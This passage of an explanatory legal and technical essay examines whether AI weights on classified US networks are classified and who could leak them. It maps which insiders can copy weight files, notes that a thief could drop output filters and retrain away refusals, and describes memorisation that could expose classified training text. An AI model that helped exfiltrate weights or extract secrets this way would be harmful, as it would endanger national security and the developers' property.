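# Are AI model weights on classified US networks legally classified, and what deters insiders from leaking them?

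## What are the weights, the networks and the people in question?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, stored as files. Anyone who has those files and suitable computers can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. The companies that build the strongest models therefore tend to keep the weights on machines they control and sell customers online access to the model. They can't do this on the US government's classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. The model has to run on machines inside the network, so the developer has to hand over a copy of the weights. Soldiers, civil servants and government contractors' staff, none of whom work for the developer, look after that copy.

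American secrecy law developed around documents and weapons, while trade secret law developed around formulas, source code and customer lists. Weights on a classified network resemble both kinds of secret, and how closely they resemble each depends partly on whether anyone has changed them since they arrived.

### What changes the weights and what leaves them alone

*The classified frontier* (2026), a newsletter essay on government access to AI, describes weights as arrays of billions of numbers. At two bytes per number, a common format, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which a pocket-sized drive can hold.

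Running a model is called inference. The computer cuts the user's text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and combines those lists with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This process only reads the weights, so even after ten thousand questions about submarine movements, the file is identical to the one the developer delivered. Any secrets in the questions are stored in the machine's working memory and perhaps in chat logs.

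The same holds when the system looks up classified documents to answer a question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes an analyst asking how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a private library of intelligence reports and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Secure versions often erase the question and answer when the session ends. The reports stay in the library, where the agency can control who may search them.

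Training does change the weights. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output was from the wanted one, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Repeating this over enormous quantities of text produces the base weights, meaning the weights as the developer supplies them. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works, usually with far less data and on a narrower subject. If an agency fine-tunes a model on its own reports, the fine-tuned weights depend on those reports, and some of the text may be recoverable from the model, which researchers call memorization. German writes that the right prompting could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training.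 That is probably too strong, since models reproduce some passages word for word but keep only a trace of most others. Still, a report of Pentagon discussions about training models on secret data drew immediate criticism because of this risk.

Fine-tuning can leave the developer's base weights unchanged. In a widely used method, engineers freeze them and train a small additional set of numbers, called an adapter, whose effect the computer adds to that of the base weights. For a block of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers, an adapter might consist of two smaller blocks, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, about a third of one percent of that total. If the agency keeps the adapter in a separate file, that file contains everything the government's data contributed. The agency can also merge the adapter and the base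 weights into a single file, which doesn't show what came from each.

### Classification, clearances and classified networks

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for government secrets. It has three levels, based on the harm to national security that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Agencies put especially sensitive material in compartments that most people with a Top Secret clearance cannot access. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy has its own clearances for it.

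A clearance is an agency's finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. To see a particular file, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that someone authorised to hold the information has determined that the person needs it for a government task. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whom German interviewed, gave the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who does not need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology.

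System administrators often have permissions over files they have no need to read, because they must keep those files available, backed up and in working order. As a result, the people who can open a file are not always the people who should under need-to-know. With weights, it matters more who can open the file, because a thief can profit from copying it without understanding it.

A network is classified when the responsible official has authorised it to carry information up to a stated level. Authorisation depends on conditions such as cleared users, guarded rooms, controls on removable drives, and either separation from public networks or encryption strong enough to substitute for it. The Pentagon uses impact levels for cloud computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 refers to networks that handle Secret data, and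 Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. New software is slow to reach such networks, and an expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office inside the Pentagon takes months.

A network's classification level is the highest level of information it may carry. Unclassified files travel over Secret networks every day. How far the network's level applies to a commercial product installed on it is a legal question that can't be settled from the engineering.

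### From the developer to the classified machine

The best-documented delivery of weights was to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a partnership with the laboratory in January 2025. In *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, written for Vox after a visit to the laboratory, Keating (2026) reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers, for installation on a supercomputer called Venado.

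At first scientists used the model for a wide range of research. According to Keating, the laboratory moved Venado onto a secure network in August so that it could be used for weapons research, which cut off several ongoing scientific projects. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in a 28 August release that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year", but did not name the month. *The classified frontier* says the files were carried in briefcases because Venado was already on a classified network in May. Keating's dates fit better with the months of general research, and the laboratory's computers had no connection to the wider internet anyway, which was enough reason to carry the files in by hand.

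The order of events matters for the legal question. If Keating is right, the same model ran first on an unclassified machine and then on a classified one. Nobody has disclosed any change to the weights in between. The network changed, and so did the data that users could put into the prompts.

The scientists probably could not copy those files, because they reach o3 from their desktop computers much as the public reaches ChatGPT, and a chat window gives no access to the weights behind it. The people who administer Venado and its storage are better placed to do so. A private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, so the laboratory staff who run the machine are contractor employees, not civil servants. Researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence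 Livermore and Sandia, share the system. Some OpenAI staff are insiders too. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised consultations on AI safety from its own researchers with security clearances, but advising on how a laboratory uses a model is very different from controlling the disks that store it.

Military and intelligence agencies have more often received models through intermediaries. Claude, Anthropic's model family, reached classified defence networks under a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir. German recounts that the two firms operated the cloud services and secure platforms that hosted it. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) describes Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's best-known military product, as a platform for intelligence analysis and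 weapons targeting, with many prompts and workflows built on Claude. A soldier's question therefore passes through Palantir's software to a model on a cloud company's machines, and the soldier may not know where the weights are.

Agencies do not advertise who holds permissions over the files, so the table works from what each job requires.

| Step | Where the weights are | Who could copy them |
|---|---|---|
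| Release | The developer's own storage | The developer's engineers |
| Transfer | Encrypted drives or a controlled link into the network | The staff who write the drives, and the cleared technicians who load them at the other end |
| Hosting by a cloud company | A classified data centre that the company runs | The company's cleared engineers and administrators |
| Hosting by the agency | A military or laboratory computing centre | Military administrators, civil servants and cleared contractor staff with control of the storage |
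| Software platform | Usually still with the host | The platform company's cleared engineers, but only if it hosts the model or holds the host's credentials |
| Fine-tuning and upkeep | Working copies, backups, replaced disks | Engineers who train adapters, backup operators and hardware technicians |
| Everyday use | Out of the user's reach | Nobody in this role, though users can copy the model's answers |

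A host insider here is anyone in the right-hand column who works for the agency or its contractors rather than for the developer. Encryption and divided permissions can make this group quite small, but somebody still has to manage the keys and repair the machines. Host insiders may also face different punishments, because a court-martial can try a soldier but ordinarily cannot try a civil servant or an engineer at a cloud company.

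### Whose models ran on classified networks in 2026

Until early 2026 Claude was one of the few large language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Then Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is fighting in court, and allowed six months to switch to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). By then the models were part of live operations. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take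 more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the war in Iran.

On 1 May 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, which develops the Grok models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Microsoft and Amazon were chiefly supplying infrastructure and that the group also included open-source providers. If anyone can already download a model's base weights, leaking them does the developer no harm, and only a version that the government has fine-tuned could be worth stealing.

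The agreements do not mean that the models are already deployed. Breaking Defense noted on the day that some of the companies were still finalising contracts and that the Pentagon had not given dates or prices. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. The contract terms, including any on custody of the weights, also remain largely out of public view. In July, Senator Warren complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse.

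*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that the Maven work had moved months earlier, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven's users were by then working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok. So the firmest public evidence for late 2026 concerns OpenAI's and xAI's models on Maven, and OpenAI's at Los Alamos. Google has an agreement and took part in the tests, but the evidence that its Gemini models are in regular classified use is thinner. Anthropic's models had not disappeared entirely either. Breaking Defense mentioned in May that the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model, which was not then available to the public. Michael also spoke of moving work, not of deleting files.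 An unused copy of Claude's weights is as easy to steal as one in daily use, and perhaps easier, since fewer people would be watching it.

GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal that the Pentagon opened to its whole workforce in December 2025, is for unclassified work. It had over 1.3 million users within five months, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that two more model families were added in August. The same developer can have one model on GenAI.mil and a near-identical one on a Secret network, with different people in charge of each.

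An administrator who takes model weights from the Secret network is taking files that a company made and the government guards. Are those weights classified information, a company's trade secret, or both? What charges would the leaker face, and what punishment is likely? And what does the developer lose if its weights leak, or if the government decides they are too secret to return?

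## Can a developer's base weights be classified, and does running them on a classified network make them so?

Installing a model on a classified network does not make its weights classified. Under the rules that cover most US government secrets, information becomes classified when an authorized official decides that it needs protection, and the official can classify it only if the government has a particular kind of stake in it. Base weights that a company trained with its own money and data and then licensed to an agency probably don't qualify. No published court ruling or agency decision settles the question, so this argument rests on the wording of the rules, which is clear on some points and gives little guidance on others.

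### The four conditions

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the classification rules and is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the government. In August 2026, its director described the order as the source of the rules on Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June memorandum on AI in national security, replaced an earlier memorandum on AI but did not change the order.

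Section 1.1 of the order allows original classification only if all of these hold:

1. An original classification authority makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or has it under its control.
3. The information falls within one of the eight categories in section 1.4.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

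The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with a written delegation have original classification authority, but a developer or the technician who loads the drives does not. The official who approves a network for Secret data decides whether the machines are safe enough to hold secrets, not whether any particular file on them is classified. So somebody with original classification authority would have to decide that a given model's weights are Secret. The order requires that person to mark the level, the reason, their own identity and a date or event for declassification. A decision to classify the weights stands even if the markings are missing, so a leaker can't rely on their absence.

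The subject categories are broad. One covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and another covers the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. A model that can find flaws in other people's software would fit easily into either.

Whether disclosure would do damage depends on the model. If anyone can already download the base weights, an official would struggle to describe any harm from releasing them again. The damage is easier to describe for the strongest closed models. A foreign intelligence service may be able to buy access to such a model under a false name, but with the weights it could run the model in private, train it to stop refusing requests and use it as heavily as the service's computers allowed. Under the order, information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, though nobody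 can enforce this in court.

An official willing to classify a top model's weights would have little trouble meeting the conditions on authority, subject and damage. The obstacle is the condition on ownership, production and control.

### Does the government own, produce or control base weights?

This condition appears twice in the order. Section 6.1 includes it in the definition of "information", so material in which the government has no such interest isn't information under the order.

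Ownership is the easiest part to settle. An agency that licenses a model doesn't own its weights, just as an office that licenses a spreadsheet program doesn't own the program. The government could buy a model outright, but this is unlikely for a flagship product because the developer would then need the government's permission to keep selling it to others. The public can't check who owns the weights without seeing the contracts.

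Whether a developer produced the weights for the government is a little harder to decide. A company that trains a general model for the whole market and later licenses it to the Army did not produce it for the Army. If an agency orders a model and pays for the training, the developer did produce it for the government. In a case between these two, an agency might pay a developer to adjust its commercial model before delivery so that it refuses fewer questions about weapons. The adjusted weights contain no government data and are still base weights in the sense used here. But the developer arguably produced this version for the government, so it might meet the condition even though the commercial version does not.

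A real dispute could arise over control, which the order doesn't define. The regulations that implement the order, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions*, define it as the authority "to regulate access to the information", held by the agency "that originates information, or its successor in function". The Department of Defense's classification manual, *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), has the same definition.

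An agency that receives weights from OpenAI did not originate them, and it does not fully regulate access to the information. The agency controls its own copy and decides who may open it, but it has no say over the copies in OpenAI's data centres, which OpenAI's engineers handle every day.

The best reason for caution about the answer is a respectable argument for reading "control" more broadly. If only the agency that originated information can control it, the word seems to add little, since the government will usually have produced whatever its agencies originate. Lawyers generally prefer a reading that gives each phrase its own meaning. On that approach, "control" should cover at least some material that came from outside the government, and weights on a guarded government disk are a natural candidate.

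The Pentagon's specific rule on private research, however, is hard to reconcile with the idea that possession amounts to control. It covers independent research and development by a contractor that had no access to related classified information. The Pentagon may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them, or the contractor asks for classification, in which case the contractor keeps ownership. Under the manual, if a contractor submits its work for a decision and then refuses to go through the clearance process, the work stays unclassified as long as the government has no proprietary interest in it. The Pentagon already holds a copy by that stage, so the rule would have no purpose if holding a copy amounted to control.

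A training run that investors paid for, and that no government contract required, fits the ordinary meaning of "independent research and development" well, even though the term comes from defence contracting and an AI company might not use it in its accounts.

A separate and even stricter regulation covers companies that hold classified contracts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if (1) it incorporates classified information to which the contractor had prior access, and (2) the government wholly or partly owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. Base weights trained on web pages and books contain no such classified information, leaving aside any leaked documents in the training data, so they fail the first condition whether or not the government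 controls them. NASA has its own rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proprietary information*. If the agency rejects a company's proposal but thinks it would merit classification under government jurisdiction, its remedy is to advise the company why safeguards would be appropriate.

Agencies can amend the rules on private research, which are in their manuals and regulations rather than in the order. The order itself doesn't require private information to incorporate classified material, and a president can amend it. The Pentagon could also satisfy its own manual by acquiring a proprietary interest, and the manual doesn't specify how large that interest must be. An ordinary licence lets the user run a program but gives them no property in it. If such a licence were enough, the Pentagon could classify all the commercial software it had installed, including Microsoft Word. A contract that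 gave an agency exclusive rights in a particular version would be a stronger basis for classification.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Contract clauses to this effect give the agency more power over the running system, and a government lawyer might cite them as evidence of control. But they concern who can switch off or alter the system, while the classification rules concern who can regulate access to information. A developer can lose the power to disable or alter the government's copy and still regulate access to its model.

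### Limits on the power, and how a developer could object

Even when all the conditions hold, section 1.7 of the White House order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

The ban on classifying information to restrain competition is the most relevant limit for AI companies, because a classified model would be very hard to sell. If an agency classified one developer's weights but left a rival's equally capable model on the market, the first developer would have an obvious complaint, especially if it had recently quarrelled with the administration. But the ban applies only when restraining competition is the purpose, so classification that harms a company's business as a side effect does not breach it. An official with a plausible security reason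 will rarely state a commercial one.

The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This helps protect a paper on how networks learn, but it gives finished weights much less protection because they are a product. The government could also easily show that a model the military already uses for intelligence analysis is clearly related to national security.

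In principle, a contractor that disagrees with a classification can challenge it without reprisal. It goes first to the contracting agency and, if the agency hasn't responded after 120 days, can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose decisions bind the whole government unless the President overturns them. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals pending in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Until there is a decision, the contractor must protect the information at its assigned or proposed level, whichever is higher. A wrongful classification could therefore last for much of a model's commercial life. The order gives companies no right they can enforce against the government in court, but officials who knowingly or negligently violate it when classifying information face sanctions ranging from a reprimand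 to removal.

### The same file on two drives

It is easy to confuse the status of a file with the status of the drive that holds it, and the two can differ.

One copy of a developer's base weights might be in its data centre and another on a drive attached to a Secret network. If the two copies have the same checksum, a short string computed from every bit of a file, they contain the same information. The order classifies information, and it defines a document as recorded information whatever the medium. So if the weights are unclassified in the data centre, they are also unclassified on the Secret network, unless an authorised official has decided otherwise.

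The drive may hold classified data even if the weights file is unchanged. While the drive is attached, computers on the network can write other things to it, such as temporary copies of reports, search indexes, and pieces of memory that a machine moved to disk when it ran short of space. Deleting a file often removes only its entry in the drive's index and leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. After a month, the other two terabytes may contain fragments of Secret documents. The matching checksum covers only the weights file, and the security officer has no easy way to prove that the rest of the drive is clean. The standard practice is therefore to handle the entire drive as Secret until somebody sanitises or destroys it. Anyone who wants the weights file back on an ordinary machine has to bring it out through an approved transfer, in which a reviewer checks what is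 leaving.

The Code of Federal Regulations draws the same distinction for emails. If an employee sends an email on a classified system with a Secret attachment and nothing classified in the body, the message as a whole must be marked Secret. But the email is only a covering note, and the regulation does not treat it as a derivatively classified document, meaning new material that takes on the classification of its source.

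This may have happened at Los Alamos, if Vox is right that Venado already held OpenAI's o3 weights when it moved to a classified network. The move changed how staff had to handle every disk in the machine, but it gave officials no new reason to think the weights contained a government secret.

Facts about a copy of the weights can be classified even if the copy isn't. An agency might have good reason to hide that a covert programme uses a particular version of a model, and the file's name, its settings or the label on the drive could reveal this.

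Under this distinction, a host administrator who walks out with the drive has taken an item that the rules treat as Secret, along with whatever fragments are on it. One who manages to copy only the weights file onto a clean machine has broken the network's security rules but has probably not disclosed classified information. The second administrator could still be liable under the Espionage Act, which protects national defense information, a different category from classified information. Few people in that position could be certain that they had taken only the weights.

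### Where the classified data goes when people use the model

Using a model produces a good deal of data besides the weights, and much of it can be classified.

| By-product | What it contains | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The user's questions, any pasted text, and whatever the model restates from it | The session, or longer if the platform saves conversations |
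| Logs | Records for auditing and fault-finding, sometimes with full prompts | Often months or years |
| Caches | Intermediate numbers that the computer keeps so that it need not process the same text twice | Seconds to hours, longer if the system writes them to disk |
| Retrieval stores | The documents the system searches, plus lists of numbers that represent their meaning | As long as the agency keeps the library |
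| Saved memory | Notes about a user or task that the system carries into later sessions | Until someone deletes them |

Caches and retrieval stores are easy to overlook because, like weights, they are largely numbers. Base weights depend only on what the developer used in training, but a cache entry is produced by passing a particular piece of text through the model. If that text is a Secret report, someone with the same model may be able to recover some of its wording from the entry. The lists of numbers in a retrieval store have the same weakness.

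A careful host would store these by-products separately from the weights, so that the weights are easier to return or delete later. In practice, software tends to save files wherever its installer configured it to, and logs can build up in a model's folder.

ISOO (2026) addressed AI directly in Notice 2026-01, published on 30 March. The notice's one firm prohibition is that agency staff may not enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information. The same applies to controlled unclassified information, a lower category of sensitive material, when a system does not meet the standards for protecting it. Beyond that, ISOO mostly advises agencies to have their technology, security and classification staff examine each system together.

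To help with those examinations, ISOO describes several types of AI system. An open system takes in new inputs and may adapt, for example by updating its outputs or internal parameters. A closed system changes only when developers or administrators modify it. An asymmetric system can draw on outside information but does not spread what the user enters beyond the session or a boundary the administrator sets. These categories do not depend on whether a model's weights are public. A model that anyone can download would be a closed system if an agency ran it offline with its weights frozen, and a proprietary chatbot that learned from its users would be an open one.

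Language models fit these types awkwardly. A model with frozen weights looks closed, but ISOO also associates closed systems with consistent output for identical inputs, and chat models usually choose their next word partly at random. If the model is connected to a retrieval store that grows every day, the system as a whole looks partly open even though the weights never change. For classification, the useful question is whether classified input can alter the parameters. ISOO mentions systems that update their parameters but attaches no consequence to whether a system does so. The notice sets no rule for weights. It neither gives them the classification level of the network they run on nor exempts them from that level, so the general order governs.

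Classified guidance may exist, because the June memorandum called for a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems, both within 90 days. An annex could require agencies to handle weights as Secret. It could remove the order's condition about ownership and control only if the President used it to amend the order.

### Nuclear data and patent applications

Two statutes allow secrecy for private information without the four conditions.

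The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the more important of the two. It covers Restricted Data, which is all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. No official has to classify it first, and the government does not have to own it. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data entirely to the Act.

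The main test of how far this goes came in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and worked out an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish. The government sued to stop it. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government conceded the underlying information was publicly available, but argued that the danger lay in setting out concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper published similar material, and the magazine then ran the article. One trial judge was therefore willing to apply the Act to a private synthesis of public facts, but no appeals court ruled on whether that was right.

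Zhang and Henderson think base weights might be born secret if training has embedded nuclear weapons information in them in a form that the public can retrieve. They suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to that information would be secret. They also distinguish open models from closed ones. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, and in that case perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

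A leak would undo that last distinction, because filters often run as separate software that whoever holds the weights can leave out. If a closed model's weights contain retrievable weapons data, a thief can retrieve it just as a member of the public could from an open model. Identifying which weights hold that data would be close to impossible, because training spreads what a model learns across many numbers, most of which also help with unrelated tasks such as French or cooking.

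It is harder to say whether an ability counts as data. If a model recites a weapon design from its training text, the weights contain the design in some usable sense. If it instead works out a design step by step from textbook physics, it is less clear that anything secret existed before the user asked. Zhang and Henderson mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. By their account, the government classified his work but not Phillips himself, who presumably could have written the paper again. A court's decision about weights would depend on whether it thought they were more like the paper or the student, and no court has had to decide this in a reported case.

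The Act does not make weights classified just because they are stored or used alongside Restricted Data. Scientists at Los Alamos can put Restricted Data into their prompts, and the logs and caches will then contain it too. But o3's base weights would be Restricted Data only if they already contained such data when they arrived at the lab.

The Invention Secrecy Act, which the Department of Defense manual calls the Patent Secrecy Act of 1952, is much narrower. When somebody applies for a patent, the government can order the invention kept secret if publication would harm national security, even if it has no property interest in the invention. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The Pentagon then classifies the application only if its contents warrant that, and treats it as controlled unclassified information if they only need safeguarding. But the process starts with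 a patent application, and developers don't patent weights, because a patent eventually requires public disclosure and the value of weights depends on nobody else having them. A secrecy order could cover a new training method or chip design that a developer tried to patent, but it is unlikely to cover the weights themselves.

### Proposals to classify frontier weights outright

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes changing the law to regulate models in tiers by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy around particularly sensitive assets, including weights. High-risk models would fall under a new kind of classification that makes both the models and the techniques for making them state secrets, with government-audited data centres and federal clearances for staff. The tests for the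 top tier would include autonomous decision-making, strategic planning, and whether a model keeps its goals under adversarial conditions.

The proposal carries some weight because Arnold has written at length on the harms of excessive government secrecy. Arnold argues that companies can't be expected to defend themselves alone against a hostile state's intelligence service, and that their current defences are poor. One example, from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, is a type of attack that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Arnold's call for a new system is significant because the existing one has no obvious place for a secret that belongs to a private company.

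A new system would probably need a statute. An executive order can direct officials, and a contract can bind a company that signs it, but without such a contract, some other law would have to require a company to keep its own files from its employees. The Atomic Energy Act does this for nuclear data. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take that Act as the precedent for classifying AI research and conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation, partly because courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic and political importance.

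Free speech is the next obstacle, and a larger one for classifying research than for classifying weights. A law that stopped scientists from publishing their findings would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about export licences for an encryption program, in which judges treated source code that people can read as speech but did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. Weights seem closer to object code, because they are billions of numbers that no human can follow. The prediction seems right, but *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and a developer of open models would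 argue that releasing weights is how researchers in this field share their work. If the First Amendment does not protect weights, Congress could classify them more easily than the papers that explain how to make them, and a determined rival could still learn the methods from those papers.

The practical difficulties may be worse than the constitutional ones. If the present rules on clearances and need-to-know applied to a commercial model, they would cover the developer's research staff, many of them foreign nationals, and the operators of every data centre that serves the model to customers. A company could hardly keep selling the model on the open market under those conditions. It is also unclear when the secrecy would begin, because weights change with every step of training and nobody can tell whether a model has passed Arnold's thresholds until testers examine it. Under a rule that applied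 from creation, a training run that passed those thresholds would become classified partway through without anyone knowing.

Arnold's plan has a timing problem. Arnold notes that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve over months. The models that prompted the law would therefore be out of date by the time the data centres were ready, but under the current order's default they would stay classified for ten years.

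The administration has so far preferred less forceful measures. The White House memorandum calls for partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure advanced models, including help with vetting their staff. Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, set up voluntary government testing of new models before release. The America First Policy Institute describes a "classified benchmarking process" for deciding which models the scheme should cover, so the government's test is classified, not the company's weights. When officials wanted to restrict access to a frontier model that month, they used an export control directive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, a group of senators asked the administration which legal authorities it meant to rely on to restrict models' development, release and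 customer access, and what public standards it would use to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict.

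## Do weights trained on classified data become classified?

Weights trained on classified data probably do become classified in most cases, although no published rule settles the matter. When an agency fine-tunes a model on Secret reports, the new weights depend on those reports, unlike the developer's base weights, and the staff who handle the file will almost certainly mark it Secret. Whether the law requires that marking depends on whether the weights contain information from the reports or were only influenced by them. Experiments suggest that fine-tuned models often contain some information from their training data, and nobody can yet prove that a given model doesn't.

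### The training plan of March 2026

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, language models on classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, where engineers would pair a copy of the model with the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

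Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that a model shared across the whole Defense Department could give users information above their clearance, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. An insider at the organization hosting the model could take the same information out of the building by copying the weights.

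There is no public evidence that training on classified data has begun. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes the May 2026 agreements as covering deployment, and the announcement did not mention training. But the agreements include open-source models, which an agency could fine-tune without the developer's help.

The contracts are more suggestive. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that reporters sued to get, covering the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four contracts anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis, and all four let the Pentagon share benchmark datasets with the companies. Benchmarks measure a model and need not be used to train it, though developers often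 use the results to decide what to train next. A February 2026 amendment also places OpenAI engineers with military units. The government redacted much of the text, including the products it later added to the contracts, so the redactions could include a clause on classified training. In September Vincent described the models on GenAI.mil as government-tuned, but that portal is for unclassified work.

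Fine-tuned models already run on classified networks. *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 journal comment on intelligence law by the law student Tal Feldman, gives the example of Defense Llama, which the contractor Scale AI made by fine-tuning Meta's downloadable Llama model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides. In *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (1 December 2026), Scale AI reports that it fine-tuned a small open model for intelligence writing with a War Department customer. The model runs on portable devices, so officers can use it in the field when communications are down. Scale AI doesn't disclose whether the training texts were classified. If they were, each device may hold a Secret file, and a device in the field is much easier to lose than a server in a guarded room.

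### Is a set of weights the old information in a new form?

Most classified documents get their status from earlier ones. Under the White House's 2009 order, derivative classification means that someone incorporates, paraphrases or restates already classified information, or generates it "in new form", and marks the result to match. An analyst who summarises a Secret cable marks the summary Secret without needing original classification authority.

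Training doesn't summarise anything in the ordinary sense, so the relevant words are "incorporating" and "generating in new form". All four verbs in the definition take the same object, "information that is already classified", so the new material must contain that information, not just have been made with its help. Otherwise, an analyst who learned to write well by reading Secret reports could no longer write unclassified memos.

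One side argues that weights store the training data. A compressed archive of Secret reports is Secret even though its bytes look nothing like English. If a prompt can make a model reproduce a report, its weights are a kind of archive too. Restating a classified fact also counts, as when a model gives a missile's true range in its own words.

The opposing view is that weights are statistics. Feldman argues that training leaves no stored copy of any document and only changes the weights that shape the model's responses. Much of what a model learns from intelligence reports is general, such as their layout, their abbreviations and how analysts express doubt. The size of base weights also supports the argument. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), or very roughly 60 terabytes. The version with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight,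 so it can't hold more than a small part of its training text.

Fine-tuning reverses those proportions. If an agency trains the same model on 10,000 reports of 2,000 words each, the text comes to about 120 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. The weights also encode everything else the model has learned, but lack of space would not prevent them from retaining much of the text. The statistical argument is therefore weakest for the kind of training that agencies are most likely to do.

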